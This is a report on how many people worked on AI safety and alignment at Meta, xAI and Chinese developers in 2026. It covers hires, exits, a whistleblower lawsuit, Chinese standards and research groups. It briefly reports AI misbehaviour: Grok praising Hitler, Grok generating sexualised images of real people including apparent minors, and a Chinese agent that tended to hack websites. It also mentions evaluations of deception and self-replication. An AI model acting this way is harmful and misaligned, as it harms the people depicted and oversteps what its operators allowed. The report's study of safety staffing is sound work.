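Meta's most visible attempt to hire safety specialists in 2026 was its short-lived recruitment from Virtue AI, which placed the hires outside this team, at least on paper. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Song's title was vice president of AI research, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026).

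Virtue AI sold tools that automatically attack a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, and guardrails that monitor those systems while they run. This work is much more relevant to security and red teaming than to alignment. Gold notes that the start-up had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Meta lost at least three senior security researchers when the group left. It probably didn't lose any alignment researchers, because the people behind the Muse reports were already in place before the Virtue AI staff arrived.

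Shortly before, Meta had carried out a far bigger reorganisation. It laid off 8,000 employees and moved 7,000 others into new AI teams, Chandler (2026) reported in early June in *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*. The layoffs equal about a tenth of the 75,945 people Meta employed a year earlier. There is no breakdown of either group by type of work. Some of the 7,000 could now be doing embedded safety work, and some of the 8,000 could have been doing it before they were laid off.

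In a post of 15 September, the company's strongest public claim about its priorities, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had delayed releasing Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind. Kanchwala covered the post as news in *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*. If the delay happened as Zuckerberg describes, it is better evidence of commitment than a pledge, because a delay of that length is expensive. It is poor evidence of staffing, because a company can hold back a model while a handful of people finish their tests.

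Zuckerberg also argued that labs have a commercial reason to improve alignment because people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask. In that sense of the word, an engineer who makes the assistant better at following instructions works on alignment. If Meta ever publishes an alignment headcount, it could be large simply because it includes such engineers.

### Counting the names

This count includes a person if a Meta document or the person's own professional profile from 2026 shows them working on safety or alignment at Superintelligence Labs, and no later report says they have left.

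| Person | Evidence | Kind of work | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Li | Contact on the June and July 2026 reports | Frontier safety and alignment | Yes |
| Felix Binder | Own profile, MATS | Alignment | Yes |
| Summer Yue | Contact on the April and June 2026 reports, absent in July | Frontier safety and alignment | Yes, with less confidence |
| Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo | Hired in June 2026, leaving by October | Security and red teaming | No |
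| Alexandr Wang | Decides on risk thresholds | Runs the whole division | No |
| The 35 authors of CyberSecEval and Prompt Siren | Papers from 2023 to 2025 | Mostly security | No, since the papers do not show who is still at Meta |

By this count, at least three people worked on alignment and safety at Meta in mid-2026. Only Binder describes the job as solely about alignment. The count is low mainly because Meta credits its reports to teams. If Meta had named individual contributors, as many developers do in their technical reports, the same counting rule would probably have produced a much longer list. The count therefore reflects Meta's publication practices at least as much as its hiring, and it isn't comparable with a count from a company that names everyone.

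The evidence indicates that in 2026 Meta had a working group that tested its models for severe risks and for misaligned behaviour, a separate AI security team, and at least one researcher who worked full time on alignment. The group very likely had more than three members. The amount of work it published would fit a total in the low tens, or a smaller team with a lot of automation and outside help. Meta has not said how many people belong to either team, who holds the post of Director of Alignment and Risk, or how much of the combined team's time goes to alignment. It has also not said how many of the roughly 600 people it cut in October 2025 worked on safety.

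## How many people have worked on safety at xAI?

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, according to a February 2026 Washington Post article by Siddiqui and colleagues. That is still the best public count. Court papers, farewell posts and other press reports name seven people who had some responsibility for safety at the company between 2024 and early 2026. At least five of them had left by mid-February 2026.

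### Where the figure comes from

The Post interviewed more than six former employees of X and xAI, spoke to people familiar with Musk's thinking and obtained internal documents. Two of these people said the safety team had "two or three" members. The main uncertainty is whom they counted. The range could mean that the team changed size during the year or that the two people disagreed about one colleague.

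The team worked on frontier safety, and its job was to prevent major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok's help. Siddiqui and colleagues compared it with the dozens of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. McAleese estimated only 15 at OpenAI, probably because he counted a narrower group of technical researchers. xAI's team was much smaller on either comparison, at one-fifth the size for three people against 15 and one-eighteenth for two against three dozen.

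Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one. The lack of a denial adds little support for the Post's figure, because xAI rarely engages with reporters. A month earlier, it had sent CNN only an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to Gold in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. Gold described xAI's safety team as small compared with its competitors' before the Post put a number on it. But CNN and the Post may have spoken to some of the same former staff, so Gold's description is not quite an independent confirmation.

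The Post also reported that safety staff at X, the social network owned by the same company, struggled to work out which xAI team to contact when they had concerns about Grok. This is consistent with xAI having a very small safety team.

The size of the rest of the company is less certain. Developments Today's *Another Monday Night Exit* says that xAI reportedly had about 1,200 workers in March 2025, roughly 900 of them AI tutors, and that it had laid off about 500 employees by September. If the March numbers are right, three safety staff made up 0.25% of the workforce, or 1% of the roughly 300 people who weren't tutors.

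### Safety work outside the team

Besides the team of two or three, Siddiqui and colleagues mention a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. The two groups may overlap, because at least one of the leaders worked on the same subject as the team.

The tutors also influence how safe Grok is. When a tutor marks down an answer that explains how to make a poison, xAI can use that rating to train the model to refuse. But tutors apply rules that other people write, and in 2025 xAI loosened some of those rules. It had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. A person working on the image generator told the Post that by that summer it was acceptable to label AI-made nude images. Human resources staff had also told recruiters to ask prospective tutors whether they would be comfortable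 with explicit content. Counting hundreds of tutors as safety staff would therefore be a mistake, although a few of them probably spent their days on safety data.

X's own engineering team for fighting spam, influence campaigns and illegal content on the network had more than 100 people before Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022. By late 2025 it had fewer than 20, and X then laid off half of them, two people with direct knowledge of the cuts told The Information. According to the same report, the cuts reflected Musk's wish to replace as much of X's engineering as possible with Grok.

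These engineers could not have made up for a thin safety team at xAI, even before the layoffs. Gold's sources at both companies said X's safety team had little or no say over what Grok posted in public. X also caught most child abuse images by matching them against known ones, which doesn't work for a picture that Grok has just made or altered. One of Gold's sources doubted that xAI was still using the detection tools sold by Thorn and Hive. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond.

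### Did anyone work on alignment?

No public account describes anyone at xAI whose main job was alignment in the strict sense. The harms the Post associates with the safety team come from users who misuse the model. The best-documented safety project inside xAI tested Grok for political bias and unequal treatment of racial groups, which is closer to responsible AI than to alignment.

That project did measure the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being specifically asked, using a method that alignment researchers also use. The same method can test whether a model deceives its operators, but nothing on record suggests that xAI's staff used it for that.

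The jobs of two senior leaders come somewhat closer. Norman Mu led the team responsible for safety in post-training and reasoning, the stages in which a model learns which requests to refuse and how to work through a problem at length. Alex Chen led post-training work on Grok's personality and behaviour. That might have included trying to give Grok stable and honest values, as a similar job might at another company, but it could also have meant making Grok funnier or more provocative. The public descriptions are too short to show which.

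In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, insulted Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". Many researchers would call this an everyday form of misalignment, since Musk had wanted a chatbot that would reject "woke" opinions, not an antisemitic one. Somebody at xAI must have investigated and fixed the problem, but that could have been ordinary engineering work rather than the work of dedicated alignment staff. By the Post's count, xAI had no more than three such staff in 2025, and it may well have had none.

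### Seven names

xAI's safety workers can be counted by name, as Meta's could. Most of the names come from journalists and from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which opened Devin Kim's lawsuit against the company.

| Person | Role | Dates on record | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Outside safety adviser | Early 2024 to at least September 2025 | Frontier safety and responsible AI |
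| Devin Kim | Full-time member of the safety team | July to September 2025 | Responsible AI and frontier safety |
| Alex Pan | Member of the safety team | August 2025 | Not described |
| Norman Mu | Head of post-training and reasoning safety | Until December 2025 | Safety training and testing |
| Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | Until December 2025 | Probably trust and safety |
| Alex Chen | Head of personality and model behaviour post-training | Until December 2025 | Model behaviour |
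| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder in charge of research and safety | Until February 2026 | Management |

Kim, Pan and Mu are the most likely members of the team that the Post's sources had in mind. Kim joined it from another part of xAI in July 2025 and lost his job in September. If Pan and Mu were on the team throughout, it had two people in the first half of the year, three during the summer and two again in the autumn, which would explain "two or three". This is a guess, because the dates when Pan and Mu joined are not public.

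Adding Stark and Chen brings the total to five. Gold counts both, along with Mu, as having worked on the safety team, so CNN evidently had a broader idea of the team than the Post did.

Hendrycks is difficult to classify. He is a researcher who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on the gravest risks from AI, and Kim's lawyers call him xAI's safety adviser. Kim asked to speak to him before accepting a job at the company in 2024, and the two worked together on the bias project from June 2025. An adviser can contribute a lot of expertise without being on the staff, but can also lack power. According to the complaint, Hendrycks objected by telephone when Ba dismissed Kim, and Ba had Kim end the call.

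### The exits of December 2025 and February 2026

Stark, Mu and Chen each announced on X that they were leaving. The Post dates the announcements to early December 2025. In his farewell post, Mu listed what the small safety team had produced under him, including xAI's first official risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training.

Gold reports that the departures came around the time of a meeting where Musk, according to a person with knowledge of xAI, was very unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. A few weeks later, users discovered they could tag Grok under a photo on X and have it generate an image of the person undressed. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk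 said he was not aware of any naked underage images.

The Post reports that the image generator was already complying with requests to undress people in the spring of 2025, when all three safety leaders still worked at xAI as far as anyone knows. One employee put the compliance rate at about 90%. The images spread after the leaders, one of whom ran product safety, had left. xAI's safety staff seem to have been too few, or to have had too little authority, to stop the problem before the leaders left, and the departures may have left even fewer people to deal with it as it grew.

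Ba left on 10 February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, describes him as a co-founder who had led research and safety at xAI. Another co-founder, Tony Wu, had left the day before, and at least six other researchers had gone within a few weeks. Six of the twelve founders had now left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that only two co-founders besides Musk remained by mid-March. Musk said he was rebuilding the company from the ground up.

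How much Ba's exit mattered for safety depends on which description of him is accurate. Nolan's suggests that xAI had lost the most senior person responsible for safety, while Kim's lawyers say he called AI safety useless. Both could be true if he was formally in charge of work he did not believe in. In that case, he should not be counted among the people who worked on safety at xAI, even though he was formally responsible for it.

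### Did the safety team quit, or did xAI dismiss it?

*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge three days after Ba's announcement, includes interviews with two former employees. One, who had left earlier that year, said that xAI had let the safety team go and that little or no safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things such as child abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other said that there was no safety whatsoever in the company, for the image model or the chatbot, and that engineers sent their work straight to users.

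These statements conflict with the public announcements by Stark, Mu and Chen, who presented their departures as their own decisions. Kim's lawyers give a different account, in which Ba fired Kim and most of the remaining team then left. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes Musk as writing that a reorganisation, carried out for speed of execution, had required the company to part with some people. His remarks don't resolve the conflict, because he did not say whether any of those people worked on safety and the reorganisation came two months after the December exits.

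A few explanations could reconcile the accounts. xAI may have let people it forced out announce that they had chosen to leave, as employers often do. The senior staff may have resigned while xAI dismissed junior colleagues who never posted about it. Or The Verge's source may have been speaking loosely about a team that xAI failed to replace.

Whether the staff were dismissed or resigned hardly matters for the headcount, because the team was nearly empty by early 2026 according to all the accounts. It matters more for judging the company's intentions. Dismissals would mean that xAI chose to do without a safety team, whereas resignations would suggest something closer to neglect, and the company might still have meant to keep the team.

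Field also found no mention of a safety team on the organisation chart that Musk shared after the February changes. The chart listed four areas: the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and Macrohard, a project that aims to imitate the work of entire companies in software. This is decent evidence that safety had no top-level division, but much weaker evidence that nobody worked on it, since a chart that broad might not show a group of three within the main Grok area. Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

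The "dead org" remark spread widely, and within days both Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* and MEXC had repeated it. All of this coverage relies on one anonymous man who had left the company and disliked its direction. The claim that there was zero safety comes from one other man, and it is too strong if taken literally, because his former colleague acknowledged that some filters were still in place.

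### New advertisements

xAI was trying to hire safety staff while former employees were describing the safety department as empty. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that the company had begun a push to recruit for the AI safety team after the image scandal, advertising new safety jobs and a manager's job handling law enforcement requests.

xAI advertised for a Manager, Safety Operations in Bastrop, Texas, to run a team of analysts. The advertisement lists "minimizing existential risks" among the job's intended results and mentions data that reinforces "ethical alignment". A researcher who searched job sites for these phrases would probably classify the job as alignment work.

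The duties are quite different. The manager's analysts watch for content and behaviour that break xAI's terms of service, act on violations and label examples that help Grok enforce the rules. The manager also oversees appeals and looks for new forms of abuse. xAI preferred candidates who had run trust and safety teams at a social media company, and experience in attacking language models to find their weaknesses was a bonus. The work was on site, included either Saturdays or Sundays, and could involve exposure to pornography and violent threats.

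The posting is for necessary trust and safety work at X and in Grok, but it wouldn't add anyone to the kind of team that the Post counted, let alone to alignment. It has since closed, which could mean that xAI hired someone or dropped the idea. Since the new recruits would lead or join a team of analysts, xAI had, or planned to have, more people in safety operations than in its AI safety team.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

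Kim's complaint is the most detailed public account of safety work inside xAI. His lawyers filed it against xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026 in Santa Clara County Superior Court, California. The details below about his time at xAI are allegations unless they have another source.

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees. He had worked at Scale AI on data that taught OpenAI's systems to recognise harmful content. At xAI he built the software tutors use to collect and grade training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead a team working on research tools, after which he reported to Ba.

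That month he complained to Ba and Hendrycks that safety had too few resources and too little support. He did not address staffing more directly in that complaint or say how many people worked on safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could offer usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed tougher tests for biological risk and more training in refusing dangerous questions.

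After Grok's praise of Hitler in July, Kim moved to the safety team full time. He helped collect data on catastrophic risks and continued the bias project with Hendrycks. In August he sent xAI's legal department a report on racial discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. On 12 September Kim briefed Musk. On 15 September Ba told Kim that the safety project wasn't working out and dismissed him. Kim had planned to demonstrate the results to the company's leaders that week.

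Ba is not a defendant, but according to the complaint, he said in the autumn of 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he just wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In August 2025 he allegedly misdescribed a coding model to avoid testing that European rules required, until Musk intervened.

There are several reasons for caution about Kim's complaint. He is seeking damages, and his lawyers argue that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares, which could be worth a great deal, from vesting. He filed three days before SpaceX's stock market listing, when publicity would hurt most. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety had named Kim its president, according to Claims Journal. The center's co-founder, Hendrycks, is the main witness to the events in the complaint apart from Kim and Ba.

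California's whistleblower statute protects employees who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, so Kim's lawyers had good reason to emphasise racial discrimination and weapons information, where they can cite statutes. They had little reason to describe research on whether Grok might deceive its developers, since they could hardly argue that failing to do it broke the law. The absence of alignment work from the complaint is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

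The complaint's account of Musk is at odds with what other insiders said. It presents him as a chief executive who wanted proper safety testing and was disobeyed by his co-founder. Blaming the co-founder, who fired Kim, suits Kim's case. The Verge's second source said that Musk was actively trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as censorship, and a person who spoke to Gold said he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". These accounts don't strictly contradict the complaint, because someone can want tests for biological weapons and also want a chatbot with few limits on sex and politics. If that was Musk's view, frontier safety staff may have nominally had his backing while staff who worked on content did not.

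The complaint is consistent with the Post's figure, but the two may not be independent. Kim had left xAI almost five months before the Post published, and he could have been one of the two people who gave the figure. His lawyers' statement that most of the safety team left after his dismissal also fits poorly with a team of three, because only two people would have remained and "most" would have to mean both. The lawyers were probably using a wider definition of the team that included Stark, Chen or others.

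xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters when it asked about the suit. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covered the filing two days after it was made public, and later coverage does not appear to include an answer from either company or a ruling. The dispute has reached politics in the meantime. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported on 18 October that a Korean former xAI engineer, almost certainly Kim, had testified about Grok's risks and his own dismissal at a New York City Council hearing.

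### What investors learned

SpaceX's plan to go public gave outsiders a new reason to ask about safety staff. In May 2026 the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards published a letter to prospective investors. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Page Hedley, a former policy adviser there, founded Guidelight to set benchmarks for AI companies' safety practices. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and The Midas Project also signed the letter.

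According to WIRED, they argued that xAI carried risks that the share price might not reflect. They asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, because it had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted a public plan for safety and governance. The answer matters for staffing because a company that only runs existing models needs fewer safety researchers than one that trains new ones. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's practices were the worst "nearly across the board" among frontier developers. The letter also credited the company for, among other things, expanding an agreement that lets the US government test its models before release.

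The letter cited the Post's "two or three" and added no evidence of its own on staff numbers. WIRED's summary gives that as the number "as of January", whereas the Post had given it for most of 2025. The January figure could have been lower or higher, because three senior people left in December and xAI began recruiting after the new year. The signatories also have an interest, because Guidelight wants to become an independent assessor of AI companies. The letter was its first public action.

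SpaceX did tell investors about some consequences of weak safeguards. Satter, Wang and Dastin, who saw a version of the prospectus in April, reported that SpaceX warned of investigations into the use of AI and the spread of harmful content. The company acknowledged allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual sexual images or images that sexualised children. It said it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had happened before. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so this was not an admission that the allegations were true.

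The prospectus contained less information about people. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a complaint made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 June by SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds. The group objected that the amended filing of 3 June did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had said he was rebuilding the company. The filing referred only to "changes in personnel" and, in general terms, to reorganisations. Ba was one of those co-founders, so investors would not have learned from the filing that the executive in charge of safety had left.

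SOC owns no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. Its complaint was about xAI's $250 billion valuation in the February deal, and whether SpaceX should have tested that value again after losing so many people. Neither Bloomberg's report on SOC's letter nor the Reuters account of the risk factors includes a figure for safety staff.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Who counts as "safety staff at xAI" depends on the date, because the company has changed structure so often. Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven co-founders. In March 2025 it merged with X, which brought content moderators and trust and safety engineers into the same business. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. The AI business was renamed SpaceXAI on 6 July, and in early October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, without giving a date. The planned change follows an order from President Trump that federal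 agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*).

Each merger makes it easier to produce a misleading headcount. After the first, the company could count people who remove spam from X as safety staff. After the second, it could also count the rocket manufacturer's safety staff, who work to prevent factory injuries and launch site accidents and have nothing to do with AI.

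The latest public information about the size of xAI's AI safety team is the Post's February 2026 report that the company was recruiting. None of the accounts above names anyone who joined the team after the December exits. Somebody has presumably worked on the safeguards for newer models such as Grok 4.7, either on a dedicated team or in the groups that train them. In September Musk signed a voluntary White House accord that asks frontier developers to set up internal controls and accept outside audits. The company would need staff to run such controls, but it has not said how many it has or which part of SpaceXAI they work in.

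## Why is safety staffing at Chinese developers hard to see from outside?

Two insiders gave the public a figure for xAI's safety staffing. Outsiders who study Chinese developers rely mostly on official documents, research papers and occasional visits. One difficulty is that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

### One word for several jobs

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety work in China, notes in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that 人工智能安全, the Chinese phrase for "AI safety", also covers protecting AI systems from attack. When the meaning is ambiguous, Concordia AI translates the phrase as "AI safety/security".

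The same Chinese document can be translated using either "safety" or "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, has "security" in the English title its Chinese drafters supplied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in the title and most of the text of its translation, because its translators thought the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage.

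| Chinese term | Usual English | What the staff may be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (anquan) | Safety or security | Any of the jobs below, or preventing workplace accidents |
| 网络安全 (wangluo anquan) | Cybersecurity | Protecting networks and models from intruders |
| 内容安全 (neirong anquan) | Content safety | Keeping a model's output within legal and political limits |
| 对齐 (duiqi) | Alignment | Training a model to behave as its developer intends |
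| 价值对齐 (jiazhi duiqi) | Value alignment | Teaching a model values, which may include official ones |

Searching for 对齐 is more precise than searching for 安全, but it still produces false matches. In Chinese office slang, the word means getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Developers also use alignment training to satisfy the censors. Yu, who tested four Chinese chatbots for the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024, writes that companies fine-tune their models to fit "core socialist values" and add keyword filters as a second layer. An engineer who does this fine-tuning may use the same methods as an alignment researcher, but the job is content safety. Yu also mentions a twenty-person group at DeepSeek that wrote safety test cases. That group could have been doing either kind of work or both.

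Names can change in translation too. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI development and safety research network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association". Someone who knew only the English name might expect a body of safety specialists with its own staff. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the founding members as universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, with no commercial developer among them.

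The same mixture appears in TC260, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards. Its new working group on AI safety first met in March 2026. The group's chair is the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a centre of frontier safety research, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The vice-chairs include people from the national computer emergency response team and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

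### Jobs that Chinese rules create

Under the 2023 interim measures, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. A technical document from early 2024 set the criteria for that assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Officials then turned the document into the national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft it.

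One provision deals directly with staffing, requiring a company to have enough "monitoring personnel" for the scale of its service. The standard gives no ratio of staff to users. Assessors are supposed to read the company's documents, judge whether the number is reasonable and interview monitors about their duties, which include keeping up with national policy and analysing complaints. The job title could easily mislead alignment researchers, who often use "monitoring" to mean watching a model for signs of deception or sabotage.

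Other provisions require work but don't set staffing levels. The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The person who labels a piece of safety training data cannot also review it. For a text-only model, checkers manually review at least 4,000 items of training data and 1,000 of the model's answers, plus 600 questions that test whether the model refuses and answers when it should. At one minute per item, the manual checks would take about 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. A small start-up could probably meet the minimum with a handful of people.

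None of this work requires an alignment researcher. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and including discrimination, copyright infringement, and harm to people's health or privacy. It does not list loss of human control or deception by the model. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of government-linked Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, reports that an early draft of the 2024 document mentioned "long-term risks", including AI deception and biological weapons. The drafters left these risks out of the first draft of the national standard.

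China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions written partly by a body that was central to drafting the standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". A Chinese company would count someone who writes such questions full-time as safety staff.

GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, as the T indicates. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing intensely and releasing models quickly. But China Media Project points out that a company can legally launch a model in China only after filing it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and meeting its standards.

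Under measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, companies must have an AI ethics committee to review projects in advance, and so must universities and research institutes. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that condition, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A committee may add few dedicated staff, because its members can have other jobs and the company can pay an outside service centre to do the reviews.

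Regulators also dropped a requirement that companies might have needed many more people to meet. A draft rule on AI companions would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final rule of 10 April requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

### The pledge of December 2024

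Chinese developers have publicly promised to fund safety teams. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's summary, the companies agreed to allocate resources to dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, for example by red teaming. They also promised to advance frontier safety research, especially on AI agents and AI in robots.

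CAICT asked the companies to submit details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams. The replies would be the closest thing to a staffing survey of Chinese developers, but Concordia AI reports only the request.

Concordia AI and China Media Project together name ten of the 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and a ByteDance subsidiary. Neither names Moonshot, which may be among the other seven.

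It is unclear what kind of team the companies had in mind, because the Chinese title of the pledge uses 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whom China Media Project quotes, saw "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking on the need to prevent catastrophic risks. China Media Project disagrees, noting that ten of the 17 signatories also had input into the national standard, and concludes that the pledge probably puts political security first, as the standard does. CAICT's later actions give Singer's reading some support. When it asked for the companies' methods of evaluating risk, it referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks for severe risks, which have little to do with political content.

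The pledge has no binding enforcement, so it is weak evidence that any particular company has a safety team. A company could arguably keep it by giving more money to an existing content safety or cybersecurity team.

### Where Chinese alignment research comes from

People outside the large AI companies publish much of China's alignment research. For its 2024 survey, Concordia AI collected papers on frontier model safety published since April 2023 with substantial Chinese authorship. It then checked the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers who guided the work are usually listed. It counted a research group as "key" if at least one member was listed there on three or more papers. Concordia AI found 11 key groups, mostly at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. Its October 2023 list had 13, and the number fell because the rule for inclusion became stricter.

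ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the few company groups on the list. It published work on "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model), which Concordia AI classes as alignment. An outsider going by the team's name would have expected work on fairness and privacy. The unlearning researchers were in the United States, so an estimate of ByteDance's safety staff in China would have to exclude them.

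The counting rule favours universities. A professor who supervises many students can easily be the last author on three papers in a year, while a company team that publishes two papers and spends the rest of its time on unreleased models would not make the list. The survey is therefore good evidence of who publishes but gives little indication of how many people do alignment work inside companies.

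Chinese safety research has grown a lot since then. Concordia AI published a new edition of the survey on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its database had collected more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The 2024 survey found roughly 130 papers in the first 13 of those months, averaging about six a month for seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. If the selection criteria stayed the same, the other 570 or so appeared over the next 19 months, at about 30 a month.

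Company researchers wrote some of the papers. In January 2025, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published one on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team had two strong models debate a question and used the debate to train a weaker model, which then gave better feedback to a strong model. This is alignment research in the strict sense. Other papers have authors from both companies and universities or state laboratories, such as a 2026 safety test for models used in science from Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance and others. A joint paper shows that a company took part, but the company may have contributed only one author.

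### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that exists mainly to support China's AI industry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, safety is not its stated focus, but it runs a widely used platform for testing models and has built safety benchmarks, including one for misuse in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it one of the most active safety research organisations in China. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has argued that safety work should advance at the same rate as capabilities work.

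In July 2025 Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the laboratory's assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The report runs to about 100 pages and covers cyber attacks, biological risk, deception, self-replication and other dangers. In one cyber test, models attempted attacks based on real, published software vulnerabilities. They did fairly well on simple flaws, but none could carry out an attack from beginning to end. In the biology tests, frontier models were better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers concluded that reasoning models were generally more capable and therefore less safe.

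The results are old by the standards of the field, and newer models are much better at cyber attacks. The results still matter for staffing because the laboratory's researchers did the testing, which didn't require the companies that made the Chinese models to have frontier safety staff. A published risk assessment of a Qwen model doesn't show that Alibaba has a team for such work. CAICT also tests Chinese models, and a good result helps a company sell its products. The CAICT benchmark covers gender bias, "public order and morality", and apparently whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which could be relevant to loss of control.

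Statements by well-known scientists don't help much in finding safety staff. Logogram contrasts Zhou with Huang Tiejun, the chairman of another state-backed institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, has often spoken about them since, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. His institute has not produced much safety research, although it has organised international discussions of it.

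### What visitors heard

In spring 2026 a group of British and American AI specialists and writers spent nine days visiting Chinese AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. The fullest account of what they heard about safety is China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by Alex Colville, who had also written China Media Project's article on the pledge.

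Researchers at several companies told the visitors that they focused on the immediate safety problems of current models. One developer who trained AI agents said the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, based partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. The developer did safety work while training models, as embedded staff do, so a count of dedicated safety teams would probably have missed the whole group.

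Moonshot's technicians called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, since the company had too little computing power for the question to arise. The remark is more credible because the technicians' side was hosting and had an interest in making a good impression, and most foreign visitors would not have been impressed by it. But it is the view of a few people at one company, who may not know what colleagues elsewhere in it are working on.

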